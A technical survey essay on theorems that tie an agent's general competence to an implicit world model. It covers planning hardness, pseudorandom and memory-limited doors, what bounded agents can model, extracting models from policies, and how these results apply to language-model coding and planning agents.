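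Allowing an agent to be slightly worse than optimal does not remove the difficulty in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. Some of these results assume that certain complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe. A failure rate of at most δ is a guarantee of this kind, with a factor of 1 − δ. For example, a robot that deals with 99 of the 100 alarms escapes 99 times in 100, so if a failure rate of 0.01 is allowed, it needn't find a perfect plan even if one exists.

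Long training doesn't solve the problem in general either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an optimal policy for a partially observed process most likely has no implementation that runs in polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited advance computation. This applies to trained networks because training is advance computation and the resulting network is meant to run within those limits.

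These results don't rule out a small trained agent that is near-optimal in the one environment it was trained for, because the approximation result concerns algorithms that compute policies and the result on advance computation concerns exactly optimal policies. Both also describe worst cases, and an environment that people care about may be much easier than the worst case.

The goals in Theorem 1 have no deadline, which makes planning even harder. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The proof adapts an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one: no algorithm can decide, for every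 such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a high enough probability. The result applies to planning because a blind robot is a machine of this type, with its actions as the symbols.

The undecidability results apply to the class of all environments. Any single finite environment has only finitely many goals up to a given depth, and for any δ > 0, each goal has a finite plan whose success probability is within δ of the best possible. A finite table of these plans satisfies the premise of Theorem 1, and it exists even if no general procedure could find it. The hardness results therefore count against an agent that is general in a stronger sense than Theorem 1 uses, one that could do nearly as well as possible at every goal when given a description of any partly hidden environment.

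The diagnostic goals are far easier. Cifuentes points out that the agent can move at random after its first action, so it only has to choose that action carefully. Comparing k with Np gives the right answer except possibly when the two are within 1 of each other. This takes one multiplication, whether the environment has two states or 10,000 hidden ones. Since the proof uses only these goals, its conclusion can hold despite the hardness results. If the goals had a deadline, however, the robot would have to find fast routes under partial observation, which is again the hard planning problem.

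### Regret relative to a budget

If no real agent can come close to the best possible policy everywhere, it may be fairer to compare an agent with the best policy it could run. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes two ways of modelling limited computation. One penalizes the agent for the computation it uses, and the other limits how much it can do, typically by treating it as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A limit fits the necessity theorems better, because a penalty would have to be traded off against probabilities of success.

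Write δ_B for the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy within a budget B. It is related to the ordinary failure rate δ by

1 − δ = (1 − δ_B) × c,

where c is the best success probability within the budget divided by the best without one. If the budget costs 20% of the achievable success (c = 0.8) and the agent is within 10% of the best policy that its budget allows, then 1 − δ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Theorem 1 applies with δ = 0.28.

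Nobody seems to have published a necessity theorem that uses this definition, but some of its consequences are easy to work out. At the plain door, c is 1 on the diagnostic goals for any budget that covers the multiplication. An agent that does well relative to its budget therefore also does well in absolute terms, and the theorem holds with δ_B in place of δ.

A cap on memory is harder to handle because there are two possible benchmarks. One is the best small policy for each goal separately. The cap hardly lowers this benchmark, since a policy for a single diagnostic goal can have the right first action built in, but an agent that must handle all the goals with the same small memory can't match it. The other benchmark is the best small agent for all goals together. Under this one, an agent with no room for any information about the door can have a budget-relative failure rate of zero, so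 good performance relative to the memory budget implies only as much of a world model as the memory can hold.

The benchmark is also hard to calculate. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search through candidate policies with a count of how often each succeeds. Researchers believe this problem is easier than planning without a limit on policy size, but still far from efficiently solvable. An experimenter will therefore rarely know how well an agent could have done within its budget, except on the diagnostic goals.

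### A door driven by a pseudorandom generator

A limit on time can change the content of the model as well as its accuracy. Suppose the door contains a small computer that draws a secret 128-bit number, the seed, at the start of each episode. At every push, the computer applies a published rule to the seed, which produces a number between 0 and 1 and a new seed for the next push. The door lets the robot in if the number is below 0.3. The robot sees only which side of the door it is on. After the computer draws the first seed, the door's behavior is deterministic.

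Cryptographers call a generator pseudorandom if no test that runs in feasible time can distinguish its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but everyday encryption relies on them.

A time-limited robot faces the usual choice between "at most k of 20 pushes work" and "more than k work". At a door that tossed a real coin with bias 0.3, the low branch with k = 6 would succeed with probability 0.608. If the robot could do noticeably better than this at the pseudorandom door, an experimenter could distinguish the generator from a coin by running the robot against an unknown source of numbers and checking whether it achieved its goal. By assumption, no feasible test can distinguish them. The best success probabilities within the budget are therefore those of the coin, apart from a negligible difference. The rest of the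 proof of Theorem 1 holds with δ_B, and a robot that is optimal for its budget switches at k = 6. The experimenter recovers a coin with bias 0.30 and learns nothing about the rule that generates the door's outcomes.

A robot with unlimited time could watch a few hundred pushes, try all 2¹²⁸ seeds and keep the one that fits. From then on it would know the outcome of every push and could achieve the goal for any k.

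| k | Time-limited robot chooses | Its success probability | Its failure rate against a robot with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | high branch | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 5 | high branch | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| 6 | low branch | 0.608 | 0.392 |
| 7 | low branch | 0.772 | 0.228 |

The time-limited robot is mediocre by the ordinary standard but perfect relative to its budget. The two standards also correspond to different world models. Questions about single pushes would get definite answers from the unlimited robot, for example that one push works and the next two fail. The same questions would get a probability of 0.3 every time from the time-limited robot.

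The seed has to be drawn afresh in each episode. If it were always the same, some policy with the seed built in could be small and fast, because running the generator forwards from a known seed is easy. That policy would fit the budget, so the time-limited robot would no longer match the benchmark.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines the complexity of a task, for an agent with a given work budget, as the length of the shortest extra input the agent would need to reach a required level of performance. If the task is to predict pushes almost perfectly after a long record of past ones, the robot needs no extra input when its work budget is unlimited, but roughly the whole current seed, 128 bits, when the budget is small. With a budget in between, it can use part of the seed and search for the rest. Given 98 of the bits, for example, it would have to search about a billion candidates for the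 other 30.

The same work describes AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and ignores how much computation this takes. AIXI gives an environment program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so the program with the true seed starts about 128 bits behind one that models the door as a coin. It gains 0.88 bits with each push and overtakes the coin model after about 145 pushes. An agent that can't carry out the search for the seed will always treat the door as a coin.

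The restless latches gave a similar result for a different reason. No policy at all could exploit the difference between those doors, so an agent's policy could not reveal it. At the pseudorandom door, a policy that exceeds the budget could exploit the difference between the generator and a coin, but no policy within the budget can. A budget-relative theorem could therefore recover an environment only up to differences that an agent can exploit within its budget.

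Limited memory blurs a model in much the same way. At the latch door, a robot with unlimited memory counts its successes minus its failures. A robot with less memory might have a counter with only three positions, −1, 0 and +1, which stays where it is when a push would take it past either end. Long after a service, the counter is at +1 for 16/21 of the time if the latch is sound and 1/21 if it is worn. At +1 the latch is therefore sound with probability 16/17, and the next push works with probability 0.765. If the robot chooses between pushes and lotteries as well as its counter allows, its choices encode success probabilities of 0.235, 0.5 and 0.765 for the three positions. These are correct averages over the histories that the counter merges, although no latch has any of these success probabilities.

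### What a small agent should model

A real agent may not have room for a complete model of its world. Javed and Sutton's big-world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than any agent acting in it. Lu and colleagues apply this to goals, arguing that the space of long-horizon goals is orders of magnitude larger than anything a bounded agent could explore with a feasible amount of interaction, so the agent's competence across them must be uneven.

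An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which every action has two possible outcomes, can have 100 unknown transition probabilities. By Theorem 1, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 at depth 201 has a policy that determines each of them to within 0.053. A single policy can therefore meet this failure bound only in environments whose probabilities each lie within a small range, and covering all possible environments takes at least 2³²⁵ different policies. An agent that can store only 300 bits about its environment can meet the bound in at most one in 25 million of these environments, with all combinations of probabilities weighted equally.

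So the hypothesis and the theorem are compatible, and together they imply that no agent is general in the theorem's sense across a big world. Richens and colleagues similarly write that regret-bounded agents are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where an agent can feasibly learn the dynamics. Their experiment shows that a lack of experience, rather than memory, can be the limit. Agents that had explored for 500 steps, about five for each state-action pair, yielded models with an average error of 0.157 at a depth setting of 50 and 0.155 at 600. These errors were about five times the error after 10,000 steps.

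An agent that can't model everything has to choose what to model, and Grimm and colleagues proposed one criterion for this in 2020, called *value equivalence*. Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states, two models are equivalent if, for each policy and function, they predict the same immediate reward plus discounted value one step ahead. Suppose the plain door opens into a hall, and a push takes the robot to the left half with probability 0.1 and the right half with probability 0.2. If each function assigns the same value to both halves, a model that sends every successful push to the left is just as good.

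Adding a function that is 1 in the left half and 0 everywhere else distinguishes the two models, which predict 0.1 and 0.3 for it. If the set contains one such function for every state, and the policies together try every action in every state, only models with the true transition probabilities remain. Grimm and colleagues likewise found that enlarging the sets of functions and policies shrinks the class of equivalent models until only the perfect one is left. The diagnostic goals in Theorem 1 have the same effect as these functions, because each picks out one transition. Value equivalence therefore allows an agent with few tasks to leave out details that, by the necessity theorems, an agent with many tasks must model.

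Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, assigns a loss to each omission and finds the fewest bits that keep the average loss below a chosen level. Suppose a door's p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot divides this range into equal parts and remembers only which part p is in. It then chooses between a push and a lottery. The table gives the average loss in success probability, first when the lottery's odds can be anything and then when they are always even.

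| Bits stored about p | Average loss, any lottery | Average loss, even lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0 |

The narrow task can use only one bit. On the broad task, each further bit divides the loss by four. If the robot has a fixed number of bits to share among several doors, it should give more to the doors it uses most. A door it uses 16 times as often as another should get two more bits. The robot would then know the places it often goes accurately and the rest of its world hardly at all, which is the kind of agent that Lu and colleagues set out to audit.

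This does not contradict Theorem 1 either, because rate-distortion theory minimises average loss over the tasks an agent is likely to meet, whereas Theorem 1 requires success at every goal up to a given depth, however unlikely. A designer with limited resources would normally minimise the average loss, so an agent built to use its memory well is unlikely to satisfy the theorem's premise.

### Getting the model out

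"Determined by the policy" means that two agents with the same policy have the same recovered model. An experimenter may still be unable to obtain that model, because doing so requires returning the agent to the same starting position for each question, stating goals it understands, and having enough time.

The number of questions is manageable for small environments. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 trials per transition, repeatedly halving the range of k takes at most six questions per transition. This cuts the total from about 100,000 questions to 12,000. The method works even if a company keeps the agent's weights private.

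However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe them, and the number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states. With 16 on-off features, there are 65,536 states and about 21 billion transitions. At a thousand questions a second, the interview would last four years with 16 features and more than a quadrillion years with 40.

Known structure can reduce this enormously. Suppose each of the 40 features depends only on the action and the previous values of three known features. Then 1,600 probabilities describe the whole environment (40 features × 8 combinations of values × 5 actions). Goals can refer to sets of states, so the experimenter can ask about "feature 7 turning on" without specifying the other 39 features, and fewer than 10,000 questions are enough. The proof still works because the tested probability is the same in every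 state that counts as a trial. But the experimenter has to know beforehand which features influence which, because the procedure doesn't determine this.

Checking the premise that an agent's failure rate is at most δ on *all* goals can be harder than extracting the model, because the experimenter would need the best achievable success probability for each goal. By the hardness results, nobody can compute this probability efficiently in a partly hidden environment, or in some cases at all. The experimenter could instead assume competence only at the diagnostic goals, where the best success probability has a simple formula, but that formula contains the p that the experimenter is trying to find.

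Richens and colleagues call for scalable algorithms to extract world models, which they hope will help people oversee agents that understand an environment better than people do. The pseudorandom door suggests a limit that no such algorithm could remove. Suppose an agent with vast computing power has worked out the door's seed, and an experimenter with an ordinary computer questions it. The experimenter can ask about one push after another and get the right answer every time. These answers determine the seed, but the experimenter doesn't have enough computing power to find it from them. Unless some goal lets the experimenter ask about the seed directly, the experimenter gets only a list of correct predictions and must go back to the agent for each new one.

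## Which results apply to language-model agents

Consider a language model that works on a company's code through a command line. An engineer asks it to fix a bug and make the tests pass. *PABU* (2026) treats tasks of this kind as partially observable processes, in which the action is a tool call and the observation is the text that comes back. For the coding agent, the terms of the theorems correspond to the following:

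- *state*: everything that affects what a command will do, including the files, the installed packages, remote servers and colleagues' unsaved work;
- *observation*: the text that a command prints;
- *action*: a complete command;
- *history*: the transcript of commands and their output;
- *goal*: the engineer's instruction, in English.

The reasoning the model writes before a command does not change the repository, so it is part of the agent's computation and is not an action.

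Suppose one of the tests passes in 70% of runs when the code is correct, and never when the bug is still there. The agent gives its fix an even chance of being right, and the test fails. By Bayes' rule, that chance drops to 0.15/0.65 = 0.23, and after a second failure to 0.08. An agent with no estimate of the 70% pass rate could not judge when to stop rerunning the test and go back to the code. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), many language-model agents do this updating only implicitly, by inferring the state from the transcript each time they act.

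### Eight departures from Theorem 1

Most necessity theorems concern agents in general. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove one with language models in mind. The table compares their result with the earlier ones.

| Departure from Theorem 1 | In the coding agent | Results that tolerate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | It sees printed text, not the servers behind it | Cifuentes (goals about states); Nayebi (bets on observations); Goyal and Yadav (with resets) |
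| Limited context window | Early turns drop out of the transcript | Nayebi |
| Changing environment | Packages get updates | Nayebi (threshold bets only) |
| Irreversible actions | It can send an email | Nayebi (threshold bets only) |
| Deadlines | It has a budget of turns | Nayebi (bets on observations) |
| Sampled outputs | It may answer the same prompt differently | Cifuentes; Nayebi |
| Uneven success | It is good at some tasks and bad at others | Nayebi (on average); Lu and colleagues (one transition at a time); Khetarpal and colleagues (on most goals) |
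| Goals in ordinary language | Instructions can be ambiguous | None |

Nayebi's threshold bets, in which the agent chooses between a prediction and a lottery with known odds, pass every row of the table except the last. They seem less artificial for a language model than for a robot, because a language model can write its bet in a sentence and then run whatever commands the experimenter lists. But an engineer who knows only that the agent fixes bugs well would still need to test whether it bets well.

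*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) models an agent whose context window holds at most a fixed number of past turns. Suppose the coding agent learns on turn 3 whether its database is the live one or a copy, and 200 turns later that message has dropped out of the window. If nothing later repeats the information, the agent has to act the same way in both cases. Nayebi's argument about merged histories then implies an average failure rate of at least ½ when the agent is asked whether deleting a table would affect customers. The diagnostic goals of Theorem 1 are much easier for an agent with a short memory. After its first action, it only has to keep running the test command, and extra runs do no harm.

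Agents also work in repositories they have never seen. In Zhu's formulation, the environment stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, and nobody tells the agent which one it is in. If we add the repository's identity to the hidden state, the enlarged environment is no longer communicating, because no command leads from one company's repository to another's. More basically, the agent cannot know on its first turn how often this repository's unreliable test passes. It can at best use an average over repositories it learned about in training, so its failure rate on the diagnostic goals may be high until it has seen some test runs. The world model an experimenter recovers therefore depends on the transcript as well as the network.

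In software, an experimenter can undo some steps that would otherwise be irreversible. Restoring a saved copy of the repository before each question supplies the resets that Goyal and Yadav assume, but it does not unsend an email. Lu and colleagues observe that realistic web tasks often depend on one step, such as logging in, picking the right variant of an item or submitting a checkout form. It is hard to repeat a checkout twenty times to take a measurement.

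The proofs don't depend on how a goal is written, so it can be in English, provided it is clear which trajectories satisfy it. A consistent misreading can be harmless. If the agent takes "at most k" to mean "fewer than k", it switches branches one step late, which shifts an estimate from 20 trials by 0.05. An instruction like "clean up the code" is a bigger problem because reasonable judges could disagree about whether the agent succeeded, in which case the agent has no definite failure rate.

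### Partial models for the actions that matter

Khetarpal and colleagues start from the idea that an agent doesn't need to predict the effects of every action in every situation. In their example, a robot arm at a table has abstract actions such as "pick up the orange block", and each action runs a ready-made controller. They define three terms.

- The *intent* of an abstract action is the distribution of trajectories that the agent expects to produce with it from a given state.
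- An action is *afforded* in a state if the true distribution there lies within a distance ζ of the intent. Picking up a block is afforded when the hand is beside it. When the hand is across the room, it closes on air.
- An affordance is *robust* if it holds in nearly all tasks drawn from some distribution. A robot can nearly always grasp a block that has nothing on top. It can place one block inside another only if some block happens to be hollow.

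For their theorem, Khetarpal and colleagues use the same kinds of sequential goals as Richens and colleagues. Let η be the probability that, on a randomly drawn goal of depth up to n, the agent falls more than ζ short of the best achievable success probability. (Khetarpal and colleagues write δ for η, but δ already stands for the failure rate here.) This definition allows the agent to fail completely on a share η of the goals. The shortfall is absolute, not relative, so an agent that always fails at a goal with a best achievable success probability of 0.001 falls short by only 0.001.

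The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, a fully observed and communicating environment, at least one state with two afforded actions, and η below ½. It also assumes that the agent's lapses on different goals are independent. Then for every afforded state-action pair, with N trials, the policy fixes an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p such that

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ 2ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ),

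where φ = ½√( (1 + ζ) / (N(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)), for any ε above 0. The printed bound lacks the factor of 2, although the proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately and should add the two.

The first half of the proof follows the familiar argument. Choosing the low branch now implies P(X ≤ k) ≥ P(X > k) − ζ, and Chebyshev's inequality again limits how far the switch can be from the mean, which gives φ.

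Suppose the robot faces the plain door with p = 0.3 and 20 trials, lapses at k = 2 and k = 11, and answers correctly otherwise. The procedure of Theorem 1 stops at the first low-branch choice and returns 2/20 = 0.10. Khetarpal and colleagues instead look for the single switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers. A switch at 6 disagrees with two answers and a switch at 2 disagrees with four, so the fit stays at 6. Lapses can move the fitted switch only if they make up at least half of the answers between the correct switch and the new one. If lapses are independent and each has a probability below one half, the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between the two switches.

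With ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the error exceeds 0.22 with probability at most 1% for 50 trials, and 0.025 for 1,000.

The bound depends mainly on the assumption that lapses are independent, and I doubt that this holds for real agents. The robot in the earlier example is certain that a push works with probability 0.4, when the true figure is 0.3. With 1,000 trials, its η is just under 0.1. The bound puts the chance of an error above 0.07 at less than one in a billion, yet this robot's error is 0.1. Its lapses all come from one false belief, so they cluster next to the switch, where they cause the most error. A language model that has learned the wrong behavior for a command would err in the same way. Nayebi's weaker bound allows for such clustered mistakes.

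The restriction to afforded actions creates a smaller problem. The agent has to return to the tested state after each trial, so the test works only if the afforded actions let it get back there. Khetarpal and colleagues compare the agent with the best agent that has the same affordances. If the arm can stack blocks but cannot unstack them, even the best such agent cannot complete the trials, and the test is uninformative.

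The proof would apply equally to goals in any notation. Only the experiments use language, where the intents are sentences in a prompt, such as a rule that a block can be moved only when nothing is on top of it.

Those experiments concern the cost of planning. If only one sequence of six actions solves a task and there are 20 actions to choose from, random search needs 64 million attempts on average. With five relevant actions it needs 15,625. (If the five leave out a necessary action, it never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues prove a second theorem about a search that occasionally tries the others.)

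In a simulator, the arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a search with a budget of four simulations used these predictions to choose actions. The "full" version considered every action. In the "partial" version, a language model first proposed the afforded actions. A third version took the afforded actions from a program that knew them. The results are averages over four runs.

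| Blocks | Version | Search score | Simulations needed | Model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | full | 0 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 3 | partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3 | partial, known affordances | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
| 5 | full | 0.087 | more than 4 | 40 | more than 10 |
| 5 | partial | 0.224 | 2.2 | 40 | 5 |

The partial version found rewards sooner but saved no calls to the model, because proposing actions also takes calls. When the plans found by search were run in the simulator, the partial version earned 1.56 against 0.79 with five blocks, and 0.21 (standard deviation 0.62) against −0.84 with seven. In all versions, the experimenters asked the language model directly what would happen next rather than recovering anything from its choices, so the theorem remains untested.

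### What time horizons measure

To judge how close current agents come to the competence that the theorems assume, we can use a common measure, the time horizon published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work and has a 50% horizon of ten hours. Its 80% horizon is then 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is under nine minutes. If the tasks are all solvable, so that the best policy nearly always succeeds, these success rates correspond to failure rates of about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. At its 50% horizon, the model is therefore at the limit where Cifuentes's theorem on randomising agents stops applying.

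The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its goal depth, however. A programmer may need two days to track down a bug, but "eventually, the tests pass" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is 1. A diagnostic goal with 100 trials of a one-second command has a depth of 201, and the trials take less than two minutes. Long tasks may well contain many sub-goals that the agent has to find for itself, but depth in the theorems includes only the sub-goals in the specification, because those are what an experimenter can vary.

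A horizon also summarizes results over many different tasks, each typically with one instruction, whereas the theorems need many instructions for the same environment that start from the same point and differ only in k. An ordinary benchmark also has little to recover, because its designers usually try to remove randomness so that scores are reproducible, which leaves transition probabilities of 0 or 1. A single trial is enough to recover such a probability, since the wrong branch can never succeed and any deterministic agent with a failure rate below 1 has to pick the right one.

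For these reasons, a standard benchmark score cannot be converted into δ over a diagnostic goal set. No published benchmark seems to measure δ directly. Such a benchmark would have to include chance events with known rates, because otherwise nobody could say how well the best policy would do.

### Reading probabilities off a model's choices

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to recover an environment's transition probabilities from a language model's choices. The closest experiment, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), recovers the probability that a model assigns to one hidden fact.

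Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, were tested on 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. Each case had 16 separate questions, three on how likely the fact was and thirteen requiring a decision. Twelve of the decision questions stated the odds at which the model should act, as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs or a bet. The thresholds were 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

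This is close to Nayebi's lotteries with K = 4. If a consistent model estimates a 15% chance that a patient has the disease, it should act at thresholds of 5% and 10% and decline at 20% and 33.3%. We can infer from these choices that its probability is between 10% and 20%. Every probability above a third leads to the same four choices, so we need the model's stated estimates to distinguish between probabilities in that range.

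Smolin and Wilder fitted a single number to each case and used it to predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was similar when they fitted on two domains and two ways of stating the odds, then tested on the third of each. The weaker models were less consistent, and many required better odds when the question was worded as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

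The number recovered is the model's own probability, whether or not it is accurate. No choice changes the patient or leads to another choice, so the results cover beliefs about a state but not the effects of actions. Smolin and Wilder name tasks with more than one decision as the next step.

Their last experiment is relevant to what counts as the agent. They had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Pooling answers across fresh runs therefore gives an average over different pieces of reasoning, which may not be the model's probability in any single run.

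Testing the theorems directly on a coding agent would take little effort. An experimenter could set the unreliable test to pass 70% of the time, show the agent a log of several hundred runs, and offer it the choice between "at most k of the next 20 runs pass" and "more than k pass". Five questions are enough to find the value of k at which the agent changes its choice, though each needs repeating because the outputs are sampled. The agent could answer by counting the passes in the log, which would show that it can do the arithmetic when asked. It would be more interesting for the experimenter to omit these questions and observe when the agent reruns the test and when it goes back to edit the code.

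### When predictions and actions disagree

Zhu points out that a language model trained on transcripts of agents at work learns, from the same objective, to predict both the next command and what that command will print. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains agents specifically to predict the results of their actions, such as the error page that a flight-booking site returns after an invalid date. An experimenter can therefore ask the model for a prediction instead of inferring one from its choices. The theorems concern only the predictions implied by its choices, which may differ from those it gives when asked.

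Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in four medical settings, asking for each in a separate conversation. If the stated probability contains all of the model's knowledge about the diagnosis, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help to predict who is ill. It did help, so the decisions reflected information that the stated probabilities left out, though the difference was small for the strongest models. On this evidence, inferring a model's knowledge from its choices could reveal information that a direct question misses.

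Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a model has the information but does not act on it. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid of 39 open cells to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step, and the environment was deterministic. Using 3,194 decisions, they estimated the agent's position as represented in its internal activations and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in value between the best move for the estimated position and the move the agent made.

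The gap averaged 0.467 when the experimenters forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. On their scale, an advantage of 0.467 makes a move about 1.6 times as likely as its rival, and 0.268 about 1.3 times. The estimated position became vaguer after reasoning. For states not seen in training, the decoder identified the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. So better moves did not come from a sharper internal map, at least not from one this decoder could read.

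I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, because part of it may be error in the estimated values. Those values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall.

None of this conflicts with Theorem 1, which does not cover agents that act badly. But the study matters for how to run the recovery procedure. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced a move. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. An experimenter who forced immediate answers to save money would therefore be testing a different, less competent policy.

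*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model earns in games against other players with the payoff it could have earned by responding optimally to its own beliefs. It reports a gap whether the beliefs are taken from the model's activations or from its statements. The game fixes the payoffs, so this comparison doesn't require an estimate of what the model values.

Some reported inconsistencies come from measurement error. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusion of a model's reasoning with what it then did. When a program searched free text for the conclusion, the conclusion and the action disagreed in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the models marked their decision with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The free text often mentioned several options in passing, and the program picked the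 wrong one.

An engineer can also store the agent's belief outside the network. The *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps an explicit probability for each hidden state in a separate program and leaves only the choice of action to the language model. Its experiments include a comparison agent that tracks the situation in ordinary prose, to test whether the explicit probabilities help. We don't need a theorem to show that such an engineered agent stores a belief, but whether its choices follow from that belief is still an open question.

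### Good plans from a poor model

Some experiments seem to contradict the theorems directly, because a network performs well even though the world model recovered from it is wrong. In the best-known case, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the turn-by-turn routes of New York taxis. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their output contained impossible streets, and they navigated poorly when forced to take detours.

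Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, followed this up by training versions of a language model, Gemma 2 9B, to write complete plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order, where every action has a fixed result. The trained planners solved nearly all new problems of the kind they had practised. Emami and colleagues then stopped each successful plan at a random step, listed every candidate next action, and recorded the probability the planner gave to each. They define a planner with a good world model as one that gives high probability to valid actions and low probability to invalid ones, such as picking up a block while already holding another.

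Some planners' output probabilities separated valid from invalid actions poorly, yet a simple linear classifier could often tell them apart from the same planners' internal activations. Planners trained on random sequences of valid actions generally did better than those trained on efficient plans, especially when the random sequences avoided returning to earlier states.

A nearly perfect planner with a poor recovered model does not refute Theorem 1, because the planners faced only goals of the form "eventually, reach this arrangement". To succeed, a planner needs one good action at each step. Its success doesn't depend on whether the other actions are useless or impossible, and training on efficient plans favors giving both kinds a low probability. The taxi networks were competent in an even narrower range of situations, since a forced detour was enough to expose their errors.

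The theorem's goals would involve those other actions. Suppose the planner had to choose between "light the red lamp, then try to pick up block A and end up holding it" and "light the green lamp, then try the same and fail". A planner with any failure rate below 1 on such goals must encode whether the action is valid. Emami and colleagues did not test goals of this kind, and the planners' training would not have prepared them for such goals.
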